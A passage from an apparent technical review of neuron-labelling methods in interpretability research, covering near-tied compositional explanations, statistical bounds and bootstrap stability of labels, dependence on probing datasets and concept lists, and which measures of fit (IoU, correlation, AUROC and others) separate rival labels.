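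These percentages don't show how many formulas score close to the best one. When both searches return the same formula, as they do for 91% of the neurons in ResNet18, the runner-up might score 0.1% lower or 50% lower. The number of exact ties is also a minimum, because both searches may return the same formula even when others tie with it.

The mean scores hide a lot of variation too. In the nine pairs of formulas that La Rosa and Gilpin's appendix gives for each network, the gap between the two scores ranges from nothing to 19% of the better one:

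| | ResNet18 | AlexNet | DenseNet161 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs printed | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Scores within 1% of the better one | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Scores within 5% of the better one | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Better score below 0.04 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

If these pairs are typical, roughly 5% of neurons in ResNet18, 5% in AlexNet and 22% in DenseNet161 have at least one known rival within 5% of the best score. With only nine pairs per network, these estimates could easily be off by a factor of two. They too are a minimum, since they include only rivals that beam search returned.

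Close pairs are more common among low-scoring neurons. Seven of the 11 neurons whose best score is below 0.04 have a pair within 5%, compared with five of the 16 neurons above that level. In AlexNet and DenseNet161, all the close pairs come from neurons below 0.04, which La Rosa and Gilpin would not count as interpretable. In ResNet18, however, all five come from neurons above 0.04, including neuron 45, which has the highest score in the appendix.

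In La Rosa and Gilpin's experiments, formulas with different concepts never had exactly the same IoU, even where rounding made their scores look equal, though they accept that such ties are possible. This is roughly what to expect with large numbers of pixels, because formulas that hold at different pixels would tie only if their hits and extras balanced exactly. So a researcher who looks only for exact ties will mostly find the same concepts rearranged, and needs to allow a tolerance to find rival formulas that name different concepts.

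### Listing every formula within a tolerance

La Rosa and Gilpin mention returning several solutions within a threshold as a possible extension, at some cost to readability, but they did not try it. Their search could probably do it with small changes. At present it discards a partial formula when

upper bound < threshold

To keep every formula whose score is within a tolerance e of the best, the rule would become

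upper bound < threshold − e

The argument for the guarantee still works. A formula in the near-optimal set scores at least the best score minus e, and the upper bound for each of its beginnings is at least that high. The threshold never exceeds the best score, so the new rule can't discard any of them. For a tolerance of 5% of the best score, the right-hand side of the rule would be 0.95 times the threshold.

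The program would also have to store every complete formula that passes the new limit, rather than only the best one so far, and at the end remove those too far below the final best score. And it would have to group formulas that hold at the same locations, so that duplicates don't count as rivals.

Precedents exist in research on small, readable classifiers, where the set of all models with near-best performance is called the Rashomon set. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) starts from an optimal rule list, a chain of if-then rules, and finds every list up to a given length whose error is within a tolerance of the optimal list's error. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) is closer to the change described here. Its search keeps every rule set whose loss is below a chosen limit, and it discards a rule set, along with every set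 that begins with it, once a lower bound on the loss reaches that limit.

Listing every near-tie can take a lot of computation. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) approximates the full set for decision trees, because more aggressive pruning makes the search faster. It also describes a more conservative version that is guaranteed to include every rule list within a depth limit. A similar approximation might suit neurons if a researcher only wants a few strong rivals for each label, but it could not show that a label has no rivals.

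For neurons, the time would depend on how many partial formulas have upper bounds between the old limit and the new one, which nobody has measured. The search would probably take longest for neurons with an IoU below 0.04. It is already slow for them because a low best score means a low limit, and the optimistic upper bounds rarely fall below it. A tolerance lowers the limit further, and every formula on the final list needs an exact score.

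Low-scoring neurons have many near-tied formulas, as an extreme case shows. Imagine a neuron that fires at random on 0.5% of locations. A label that holds everywhere would score 0.0050, one that holds at half of all locations would score about the same, and one that holds at a tenth of them would score about 0.0048. Almost any broad label would be within 5% of the best. La Rosa and colleagues saw something similar when they ran their method on untrained networks, where the labels were mostly unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or colours mixed with general concepts such as sky. A trained neuron that scores 0.03 is well above this level, but its best formula still stands out less than that of a neuron that scores 0.16.

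Search time also depends on how much the annotations overlap. In a version of the ADE20K picture collection with 847 concepts that never overlap, the bounds for ResNet18 were so tight that the optimal search needed only one exact score and about 90 seconds per neuron. Mu and Andreas also explained neurons in a network that compares pairs of sentences, with concepts such as "this word appears in the first sentence". Nearly every pair satisfies many of these concepts at once, so few or no inputs have a single annotation. La Rosa and Gilpin expect their search to be slower on such data, and listing near-optimal formulas would take longer still.

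For a large layer, they suggest running beam search first, then running the optimal search only on neurons that score at least 0.04. This would also reduce the computation needed to list near-optimal formulas, but it would skip many of the neurons where close rivals seem most common. In DenseNet161, it would exclude seven of the nine neurons in the appendix, including all five with a close pair.

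## How much does the label depend on the test data and the list of concepts?

Every near-tie counted so far arose on one fixed set of pictures with one fixed list of concepts. Researchers choose both before the search begins, usually from what has already been annotated. A different sample from the same source, a different source, or a different list of concepts can change the winning explanation even when the network stays the same.

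### How many locations are enough?

If one label scores 0.077 on a probing dataset and another scores 0.073, their order might not hold on new pictures of the same kind. Yan and colleagues, who treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, calculate how much of a winning score could be due to luck. That share is likely to be larger when the list of candidates is longer.

They separate a label's measured score on the probing dataset from its true score, which it would have on an unlimited supply of inputs from the same source. If the list is finite and the inputs are independent of each other, then with probability at least 1 − δ the two scores differ by no more than r, for all candidates at once. For IoU,

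r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

where |C| is the number of candidates and n the number of relevant locations, meaning those where the neuron fires, the label holds, or both. IoU is the share of these locations that are hits. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's, limits how far a measured share is likely to stray from the true one, and dividing the permitted risk δ among the candidates extends the limit to the whole list. Since n differs from label to label, a cautious calculation uses the smallest.

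The winner's true score is therefore at most 2r below that of the best candidate. The winner's measured score may be up to r too high and the best candidate's up to r too low, but the winner still measured at least as high.

A gap of 0.004 is a reasonable target, because that is the average gap between beam search and the optimal search on the ResNet18 neurons where they disagree. The two formulas for neuron 45 (houses and roofs) differ by only 0.0001. At 95% confidence, the formula requires these numbers of independent relevant locations:

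| Candidates | Winner within 0.004 of the best | Winner within 0.0001 of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1,198 single concepts | 1.35 million | 2.2 billion |
| 1.5 × 10¹⁰ formulas | 3.4 million | 5.4 billion |

The length of the list has little effect on how much data is needed. There are over 12 million times as many formulas as concepts, but they need only two and a half times as many locations. A list of every ten-word phrase from a vocabulary of 20,000 words, about 10⁴³ phrases, would need only 13 million locations for a gap of 0.004. The size of the gap matters much more, since halving it takes four times the data.

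A few thousand pictures contain far more than 3.4 million pixels, but neighbouring pixels mostly show the same object and the same patch of activation, so they are far from independent. ADE20K and Pascal, two of the collections in Broden, have about 30,000 pictures together. If each picture counted as one independent relevant location, the guarantee would be a gap of 0.027 for single concepts and 0.043 for formulas, which is not much use when the best single concept scores 0.059 on average. The true number of independent relevant locations could be lower, because most pictures are irrelevant to any given label, or higher, because one picture can contain several unrelated objects.

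The bound is also conservative. It allows for a label with a true IoU of one half, where sampling error is largest, while real scores are mostly below 0.2. With 1.35 million independent locations, the measured IoU of a label whose true IoU is 0.05 would typically be within about 0.0002 of the true value, a tenth of the r that the bound allows. The bound also ignores how concepts are related, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. If two formulas agree almost everywhere, sampling error will push their scores up or down together, so comparing them takes much less data than scoring each one separately.

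In a simulation with 1,000 invented concepts, they measured how far the winner's true score fell short of the best true score. The shortfall shrank with the square root of the sample size, as the theory predicts. However, they generated each concept independently, given the neuron's firing, so the simulation had no closely related concepts like "bed" and "bedroom".

If measured scores are off by at most r, the candidate with the highest true score must have a measured score within 2r of the highest measured score. A search that lists every formula in that range would therefore include the best one, with 95% confidence, even if many are nearly tied. With realistic amounts of data, that list could be very long.

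### Drawing the sample again

There is a cheaper way to see how much a label owes to the sample, and it needs no formula for r. Yan and colleagues use the *bootstrap*, an old statistical technique that imitates new samples by redrawing from the one at hand:

1. Draw pictures at random from the probing dataset, putting each one back, until the new dataset is as large as the original.
2. Label the neuron on the new dataset.
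3. Repeat until there are 100 labels.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, collect labels until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

If "bed" wins 60 runs, "pillow" 30, "sofa" 6 and "lamp" 4, the set is "bed", "pillow" and "sofa". Step 1 draws whole pictures, so pixels from the same picture stay together.

Resampling the pictures would show how weak the last term is in the formula for the invented house neuron. That term, an exclusion, was supported by three locations, while its rival was supported by two. If each group of locations lies in a single picture, the original exclusion wins about 52% of the runs and its rival wins 33%. The other 15% are ties, usually because the new dataset contains neither picture.

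Yan and colleagues tried the bootstrap on Network Dissection and on CLIP-Dissect, a 2023 method that replaces Network Dissection's annotations with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. They compared three image networks and averaged over neurons, this time counting the labels needed to cover 90% of the runs:

| | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label's share of runs, CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
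| Top label's share of runs, Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Labels that cover 90% of runs, CLIP-Dissect | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |
| Labels that cover 90% of runs, Network Dissection | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

On ConvNeXt-Base, the most frequent Network Dissection label appears in little more than a quarter of the runs. Publishing it would mean choosing one of about seven labels that fit the same pictures. On ViT-B/16, the same method nearly always returns the same label. Neither method is more stable in general, so a stability figure from one network can't be applied to another.

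The extra computation is modest because the network processes each picture only once. On ConvNeXt-Base, 100 runs of CLIP-Dissect with Broden's concepts took 65 seconds, on top of the 212 seconds needed to compute the activations. With a list of 20,000 English words, the 100 runs took 349 seconds on top of 278.

The number of different labels a neuron receives across runs needs careful reading, because a long list of words contains many near-synonyms and different runs can pick different ones. With four dataset sizes between 100 and 50,000 images, CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "merchandising", "slogan" and, twice, "signage". These labels could all come from the same pictures of signs. Another neuron's four labels included "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture", and "sculpture" is hard to explain as a synonym of the other two.

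A set with only one label is also weaker evidence than it looks, because resampling can repeat or drop pictures but can't add new ones. No resample will contain a ball pit in a dining room, so the two formulas about ball pits and dining rooms will stay tied, and a search that keeps the first one it reaches could return it in all 100 runs. Similarly, if nearly all the chest X-rays with lung opacities come from one hospital, that will be true in every resample.

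### A guarantee that needs a gap

Yan and colleagues also give a theorem about how likely the set is to contain the right label. It assumes that the right label is on the list of concepts and that its true score is higher than any other label's by some gap. The gap and the amount of data determine p, an upper limit on the chance that a wrong label wins a single run.

The main text and the appendix print different formulas for the final step, with p and 1 − p exchanged, and neither matches their argument. If the set covers at least 95 of 100 runs and the right label isn't in it, the right label won at most five. So the chance of leaving it out is at most the chance that it wins five or fewer of 100 independent runs, when it wins each with probability 1 − p. Even if p is 0.8, so that the right label wins only one run in five on average, this is less than 1 in 50,000.

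The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for near-ties, because the calculated p rises as the gap shrinks. For a gap of 0.0001, as with neuron 45, p would be far above 1 at any realistic dataset size, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. If two labels have the same true score, there is no single right label and the theorem does not apply.

A second problem affects narrow gaps in particular. The calculation treats the 100 runs as 100 separate datasets, but they all reuse the same pictures. Suppose a label is so slightly better than its only rival that it would win on just over half of all fresh datasets. If the runs were independent, the chance of leaving it out would be practically zero. But in about one original dataset in 20, the rival will by luck do so well that it wins 95 or more of the resamples, and the better label drops out of the set. So the bootstrap is a good way to discover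 rivals, but it doesn't give the stated protection against missing one.

### One neuron, three meanings

So far, we have looked at chance differences within one source of inputs. Changing the source can alter the label much more. The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). BERT is a language model from Google that turns each sentence into 768 activations in its final layer. The researchers ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections of text through BERT. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most.

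Neuron 221's top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of song lyrics or titles. Its top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date. In its top sentences from novels, a character took an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Testing on any one of these collections alone would have produced a confident label.

Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had high activations or were drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random mixtures of neurons, and 14% of the 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. Across the four collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. These figures are rough because each collection had only five to eight neuron sets. Since random mixtures showed patterns about as often as neurons did, a clear theme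 among a neuron's top sentences is weak evidence that the network uses that neuron for the theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three causes. The first is that each collection covers a narrow part of what people write, narrow enough that a simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which collection a sentence came from. The ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations overlapped for only 38% of the pairs of collections. In the other pairs, all ten top sentences from one collection activated the neuron less than any of the top ten from the other.

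Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. If one sentence about a song scores high on a neuron, similar sentences probably will too, and they share a topic even if the neuron has nothing to do with that topic. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there, and some see more than others. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set of sentences, and another reported 1.6.

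In a separate test, some regularities carried over between collections. For each neuron and each common word or word piece, the researchers checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest fifth of activations to the highest. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of the pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections. That is still far above chance for four collections together, so BERT has some directions with a general meaning, but most of the trends found in one collection were absent from at least one other.

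Each of the three labels for neuron 221 fits best on data where the others hardly apply, so they are not near-ties in the usual sense. A label that a language model writes from the top excerpts of a single text collection can have the same error, even if it scores well on more excerpts from that collection. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports a related problem with simplified versions of models.

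### Pool table or horse

For images, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, made the comparison within Broden itself. They applied Network Dissection to a ResNet18 scene-recognition network twice, once with the pictures from ADE20K and once with those from Pascal. On both collections, 123 neurons had a label above the usual threshold of 0.04. A few of them:

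| Neuron | ADE20K label | IoU | Pascal label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

The two labels in each of the first two rows differ only in wording or level of detail, while those in each of the last three are completely different. Ramaswamy and colleagues count 60 neurons with completely different labels in their main text and 69 in their appendix; either count is about half of the 123. Both labels for these neurons would have passed as detectors.

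They checked whether such neurons simply respond to two things. Only seven of the 69 scored above 0.04 for both concepts, and they conclude that polysemanticity isn't the explanation. But the check can miss neurons that do respond to two things. A concept's IoU can't exceed the number of locations it covers divided by the number where the neuron fires, so if that ratio is below 0.04, the concept can't pass, however reliably the neuron responds to it. How common a concept is varies widely between the collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those from ADE20K. A neuron that responds to horses and pool tables could easily fail the check in a collection where one of them is rare.

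The firing threshold also depends on the dataset. If the pictures don't include what the neuron responds to most, weaker responses count as firing instead.

Even pictures with the same scene label can look different from one dataset to another. Bedrooms in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else, while ADE20K shows the whole room. To estimate how far each dataset is from the network's training data, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained only the network's final layer on it to reproduce the network's original scene predictions. Agreement with those predictions was 63.7% on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20K. In a similar check on a bird-recognition model, using pictures from the model's own dataset, agreement was 89.3%.

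Directions also depend on the data, as neuron labels do. For each of 32 common concepts, the researchers trained one direction on each of the two collections to detect the concept. The directions mostly worked well, but the two for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset similar to the training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend several different ones. Pictures like the training data show what a neuron responds to in ordinary use, but they also preserve accidental pairings, such as opacities that appear alongside one hospital's markings. Unfamiliar pictures can separate these features, but a strong response to something absent from the training data may reveal little about what the neuron normally does.

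In an extreme case from *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used ADE20K, which mostly shows rooms and streets, to probe a network trained only to recognise bird species. "Pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, were among the best-aligned concepts at the highest activations. Both scores are far above the usual threshold. The labels presumably describe where the neurons fire on those pictures, but they are useless for understanding how the network tells birds apart.

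### Concepts missing from the list

Researchers usually end up with pool tables because the bird pictures have no suitable annotations. La Rosa and Gilpin replace the human annotators with a segmentation model. The user lists any concepts in words, the model outlines each one where it appears in the pictures, and a beam search builds formulas from the outlined regions as before. Researchers can then change only the list while keeping the neuron and the pictures fixed.

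For one neuron in a scene-recognition network, the original label was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. The pictures suggested shops and shop windows, but ADE20K has no such concepts. When the researchers added these concepts to the list, the new formula included them and its score rose. "Trade name" had scored highest on the original list because shop fronts usually display one.

The list of concepts also determines how detailed the label is. For a neuron in the bird network, a list of species, colours and shapes gave a formula about kinds of birds, while a list of body parts gave a formula about parts of those birds. The score was highest when both lists were used together. The first two formulas may be compatible, since a neuron may respond to one part of one species, but a reader who saw only one would not know about the other.

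A concept list that is too general produces labels that are true but uninformative. La Rosa and Gilpin also tried a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary that includes "bird" but no bird species. At the highest activations, its formulas covered 67% of the firing locations on average, but the neurons fired at only 3% of the locations that the formulas covered. When a network is given only images of birds, "bird" describes nearly every neuron about equally well.

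In a survey, 100 people rated the labels for this network from 1 to 5. The labels from ADE20K scored 3.17 for whether their concepts appeared in the highlighted regions, and those from the custom list scored 3.32. The ADE20K labels scored only 1.51 for whether their concepts were relevant to recognising birds, compared with 4.30 for the custom list. The two sets of labels came from different pictures, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that people who check a label only against highlighted regions will notice very little wrong with it.

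Even with the same list of concepts, the labels depend on who draws the outlines. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled the scene network's neurons twice, once from ADE20K's human annotations and once from the model's, using the same pictures and concepts. They split each neuron's activations into five ranges. From the lowest range to the highest, the two versions shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their labels. In the highest range, where almost half of the labels differ, the average scores are close, at 0.070 with human outlines and 0.079 with the model's.

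Some of the disagreements are trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often marks vertical tanks as arcade machines. By La Rosa and Gilpin's count, 12% of the concepts differ in level of detail or nearly always appear together, and another 17% appear together in more than half of the activating pictures. The remaining 19% appear together less often or never. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute these to gaps in the list of concepts, such as a visual pattern that the pictures share but the list doesn't include.

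They suggest repairing such gaps by looking at a neuron's activations, adding the concepts that seem to be missing and searching again. They argue that a wrong suggestion does no harm because the search ignores concepts that don't fit, but this is only partly true. As long as the other outlines stay the same, a longer list can never lower the best score, so even irrelevant additions can be expected to raise it somewhat. Yan and colleagues' bound also assumes that the list was fixed before anyone looked at the data. A concept added after studying a neuron's top pictures needs to be tested on pictures that weren't used to suggest it.

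## Which measures of fit separate competing explanations?

Nearly all the ties described so far are in IoU. Labels that tie on one measure can score very differently on another, so whether two labels nearly tie depends on the measure as well as on the neuron and the dataset. Several popular measures produce ties that a better measure would break.

### Three labels for one neuron

Suppose a neuron in an image network responds to string instruments, though not perfectly, and fires on 100 of 10,000 pictures. The label "violin" is too narrow for it, "string instrument" is about right, and "musical instrument" is too broad. With hits and extras counted in whole pictures, the common measures are:

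- *Precision*: hits divided by all pictures where the label holds.
- *Recall*: hits divided by all pictures where the neuron fires.
- *F1*: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R).
- *IoU*: hits divided by firing pictures plus extras, as before.
- *Accuracy*: the share of all pictures on which label and neuron agree, including those where the label is false and the neuron silent.
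- *AUROC*: the chance that a random positive picture gets a higher value than a random negative one, where equal values count as half. The positives can be the pictures where the neuron fires or those where the label holds.
- *Correlation*: how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. It can use the actual activations, without a threshold.

| | violin | string instrument | musical instrument |
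|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures where the label holds | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| Hits | 38 | 80 | 80 |
| Extras | 2 | 20 | 120 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.543 | 0.800 | 0.533 |
| IoU | 0.373 | 0.667 | 0.364 |
| Correlation (firing or silent) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| AUROC, label predicts firing | 0.690 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
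| AUROC, firing predicts label | 0.972 | 0.899 | 0.699 |

The neuron does not respond to trumpets or pianos, so "musical instrument" has the same hits as "string instrument" and 100 more extras. The two labels have equal recall because recall doesn't count extras. If the neuron also fired on two of the trumpet pictures, "musical instrument" would rank first on recall. "Violin" ranks first on precision because precision doesn't count the 62 pictures that "violin" misses but the neuron fires on.

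The right label and the broad one have almost the same AUROC in one direction, and the narrow label has the highest AUROC in the other. Accuracy is close to 1 for all three labels, and would be 0.99 even for a label that applied to no pictures, because most pictures show no instrument and don't activate the neuron.

"String instrument" scores well ahead on F1, IoU and correlation. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU and adds no information here. When scores are low, F1 is nearly double the IoU, so a tolerance stated for one does not apply to the other.

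IoU also gives the two wrong labels nearly the same score, although one misses most of the firing and the other applies mostly where the neuron is silent. Reporting precision and recall alongside IoU would show the difference. Averages that La Rosa and Gilpin report for real neurons also show why both measures are useful. In one range of activations, labels from human annotations and labels from one segmentation model had nearly the same precision, with the neurons firing at 36% and 37% of the locations the labels covered. But recall was only 9% for the human-annotation labels and 52% for the segmentation-model labels, and the IoUs were 0.077 and 0.276.

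### One form for every evaluation

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, ICML 2025) fits evaluations from 19 studies into one form. Each evaluation uses two lists with an entry for every input. The first list contains the neuron's activations, and the second records whether, or how strongly, the label holds. A measure turns the two lists into a score. In this form, evaluations can differ only in the measure, the source of the second list, the inputs, and whether an entry stands for a whole input, a pixel or a token.

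Methods that look unrelated can be compared by the measure of fit they use. When researchers ask people whether a label fits the pictures that activate a neuron most, they are measuring recall. The scoring method for GPT-2 XL measures the correlation between a neuron's activations and a language model's predictions of them. A few evaluations can't be compared this way, such as MILAN's, which compares the wording of a label with descriptions that people wrote.

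"Precision" and "recall" swap meanings depending on whether one treats the label as a prediction of the neuron or the neuron as a detector for the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues define the terms as in the list above, but the same three researchers define them the other way round in a later paper (Yan and colleagues), so readers need to check the formula before they compare figures.

### Halving and doubling a label

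Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures with two sanity checks. Both start from the right label for a neuron and change its list of yes and no entries:

1. The *missing labels test* changes each yes to no with probability one half. The result imitates a label that is too narrow.
2. The *extra labels test* changes enough random no entries to yes to double the number of yes entries. The result imitates a label that is too broad.

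A useful measure should give the altered list a lower score. The researchers counted the neurons for which the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001. They did this for real neurons in eight settings, which included hidden and output layers of image networks and the output layers of two GPT-2 models. They also simulated ideal neurons that match a concept perfectly and fire on anything from half of all inputs to one in 10,000. To pass, a measure had to detect the change in more than 90% of cases in every column:

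| Measure | Halved, real | Halved, ideal | Doubled, real | Doubled, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AUROC, label predicts firing | 95.0% | 100% | 59.2% | 60.0% |
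| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 100% | 60.3% | 43.6% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| AUROC, firing predicts label | 52.8% | 60.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 60.0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 60.0% | 70.4% | 69.7% |

Only the first five passed, two others gave inconclusive results, and the rest failed. AUPRC averages precision over all the cut-offs at which a graded label could count as true. The mean activation difference is the average activation where the label holds minus the average where it doesn't.

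Recall fails because its formula doesn't include extras, so doubling the label can't lower it. Precision fails because randomly halving the label removes about the same share of hits and extras, which leaves the score roughly unchanged. Under a measure like precision, a real label that is too narrow ties with the right one if its ratio of hits to extras is the same, and beats it if the ratio is slightly better, as "violin" does.

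Other measures fail only when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the inputs its label describes, which are a share g of all inputs. Broadening the label to cover twice as many inputs cuts IoU from 1 to 0.5 whatever g is. But it lowers accuracy by only g, and AUROC by only g / (2(1 − g)) when the label is used to predict firing. For a neuron that fires once in 10,000 inputs, accuracy drops by 0.0001 and AUROC by 0.00005. SAE features are trained to fire rarely, so accuracy and AUROC will give many of their correct labels nearly the same score as labels twice as broad.

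Random changes might imitate real categories poorly, so the researchers repeated the tests on an image network with categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. They used the nearest broader category and the largest narrower one. IoU fell for 99.8% of neurons with the broader category and 91.6% with the narrower one. AUROC detected 52% of the real broader categories, up from 17% of the random ones, but this is still a clear failure.

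Passing these checks is weaker evidence than it may seem. In one test, halving the label lowered IoU for only 57% of a scene-recognition network's output neurons. The right labels for hidden neurons are unknown, so the researchers used those with the highest IoU, which favours IoU in the tests. More importantly, the checks double or halve a label, whereas near-tied labels may differ on only a handful of inputs. A measure can pass both checks and still give almost equal scores to the two formulas for houses and roofs.

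### Broader and narrower rivals

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose labels they knew, mostly output neurons that each stand for one class. They scored every neuron with every label and checked whether the right pairs came out above the wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. For one image network they did this first with 1,000 separate classes, then with about 400 broader categories added:

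| Measure | Separate classes | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.9998 | 0.940 |
| AUPRC | 0.9989 | 0.884 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.9989 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.9989 | 0.859 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 0.9993 | 0.437 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9994 | 0.187 |
| Recall | 0.9989 | 0.083 |

Every measure in the table works when the wrong labels are unrelated to the right one. The measures give different results when the list includes both "dog" and one breed of dog, which is the usual kind of near-tie.

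Averaged over image and language models, correlation scored highest (0.877), followed by cosine similarity (0.867), AUPRC (0.841), and IoU and F1 (both 0.814). One likely reason is that correlation uses the full range of activations, and no single threshold suits every neuron. The researchers recommend using measures that pass both checks, but they caution that hidden neurons may behave differently from output neurons. Correlation is a safer choice than cosine similarity, because adding a constant to every activation made cosine similarity almost useless but left correlation unchanged.

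Combining measures with opposite faults can also offset those faults. The harmonic mean of the two kinds of AUROC passes both checks on ideal neurons. For the invented neuron, this mean is 0.81 for "violin", 0.90 for "string instrument" and 0.78 for "musical instrument".

Used alone, AUROC with firing as the predictor produces narrow labels. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) found this with their own method in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. They searched for the formula with the highest AUROC, then added a minimum for the share of pictures it had to cover. One neuron in a ResNet18 first got "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of pictures and scores 0.960. With a minimum of 0.5%, the label became a formula about recreational vehicles and trucks other than pickups, with a score of 0.923. With a minimum of 1%, it became one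 about public transport and motor vehicles, with a score of 0.823. In effect, the user chooses the label's breadth by setting the minimum. Because AUROC of this kind favours narrow labels in general, the first label's higher score can't show whether the neuron is that specific.

Bykov and colleagues also test whether a label fits better than chance. For a neuron in another network, labels of several breadths all passed with p below 0.005. This test can rule out a label unrelated to the neuron, but it does not compare the remaining labels.

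### What the strongest activations leave out

Researchers often score only the inputs that activate a neuron most, because it is cheap. Recall can be measured without annotating the inputs that leave the neuron silent, while correlation and IoU require annotating every input. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that annotating a whole dataset for one neuron and one label costs about $600 with three raters per picture. Individual raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, if a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 pictures, one rater would correctly mark it as present in about 87 pictures and wrongly in nearly 1,300.

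One solution is to show raters more of the pictures where the activation is strong and an image model that needs little compute detects the concept, and then to give those pictures less weight in the calculation. This estimates the correlation over the whole dataset from about a thirtieth of the ratings. Combining several raters' answers, taking into account how often raters err, reduces the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

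Scoring on top and random inputs, as in the method for GPT-2 XL, omits the reweighting, so a label that is too broad can go unnoticed, as "2000 and 2001" did. The version in the sanity checks used 25 of the most active inputs and 25 random ones. In the simulation, this version detected the doubled label in 22.6% of cases for an ideal neuron that fires on 1% of inputs, and in 2.7% for one that fires on 0.1%.

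Labels that agree on the strongest activations can also differ further down. Suppose a neuron returns 10 for each of 40 violin pictures, 4 for each of 60 guitar pictures and 0 for 9,900 others. The score depends heavily on where the researcher puts the threshold:

| | violin | string instrument |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, top 0.4% counts as firing | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| IoU, top 1% counts as firing | 0.40 | 1.00 |
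| Correlation with all activations | 0.90 | 0.91 |

One label clearly wins at each threshold, but which one depends on the threshold. The two labels nearly tie on correlation, which is fair because "violin" describes where the neuron is strongest and "string instrument" describes everywhere it is active. For this reason, La Rosa and colleagues object to explanations based only on the highest activations, and they label several activation ranges separately.

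For language models, a label's score may not even depend on the label. Predicting an activation for every token is expensive, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI, cut the cost by a factor of about 150, partly by using a simpler question about each excerpt. In a related test called fuzzing, a language model is given a label and an excerpt with some tokens marked, and answers whether the label describes the marked tokens. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that almost every item in a set of such tests could be answered correctly without the label, by checking whether the ninth token, at the centre of the excerpt, was marked. This rule beat the language models' recorded scores.

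The paper proposes that a score should count as evidence only if the scorer beats every rule that ignores the label. On excerpts without the clue, one simulator's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when given the right labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among features, so the simulator does use the labels. But a shuffled label usually describes something unrelated, so a scorer can reject it without being able to tell "Dart code" from "code".

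### A penalty for labels that cover whole pictures

IoU passes both checks, but it penalizes a wrong location right beside the firing region as much as one in a different picture. Its low values are also easy to misread. If a label and a neuron cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.1 means that the neuron does not fire at 82% of the locations where the label holds.

Another objection is that IoU-based searches rely too much on scene labels. When a search for three-concept formulas on ResNet18 used IoU, the formulas for 460 of 512 neurons included at least one scene label, and those for 118 neurons included three. But even those 118 neurons mostly fire in small parts of a picture.

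ImRoU, a variant of IoU from 2022, reduces the credit for overlap that would occur by chance:

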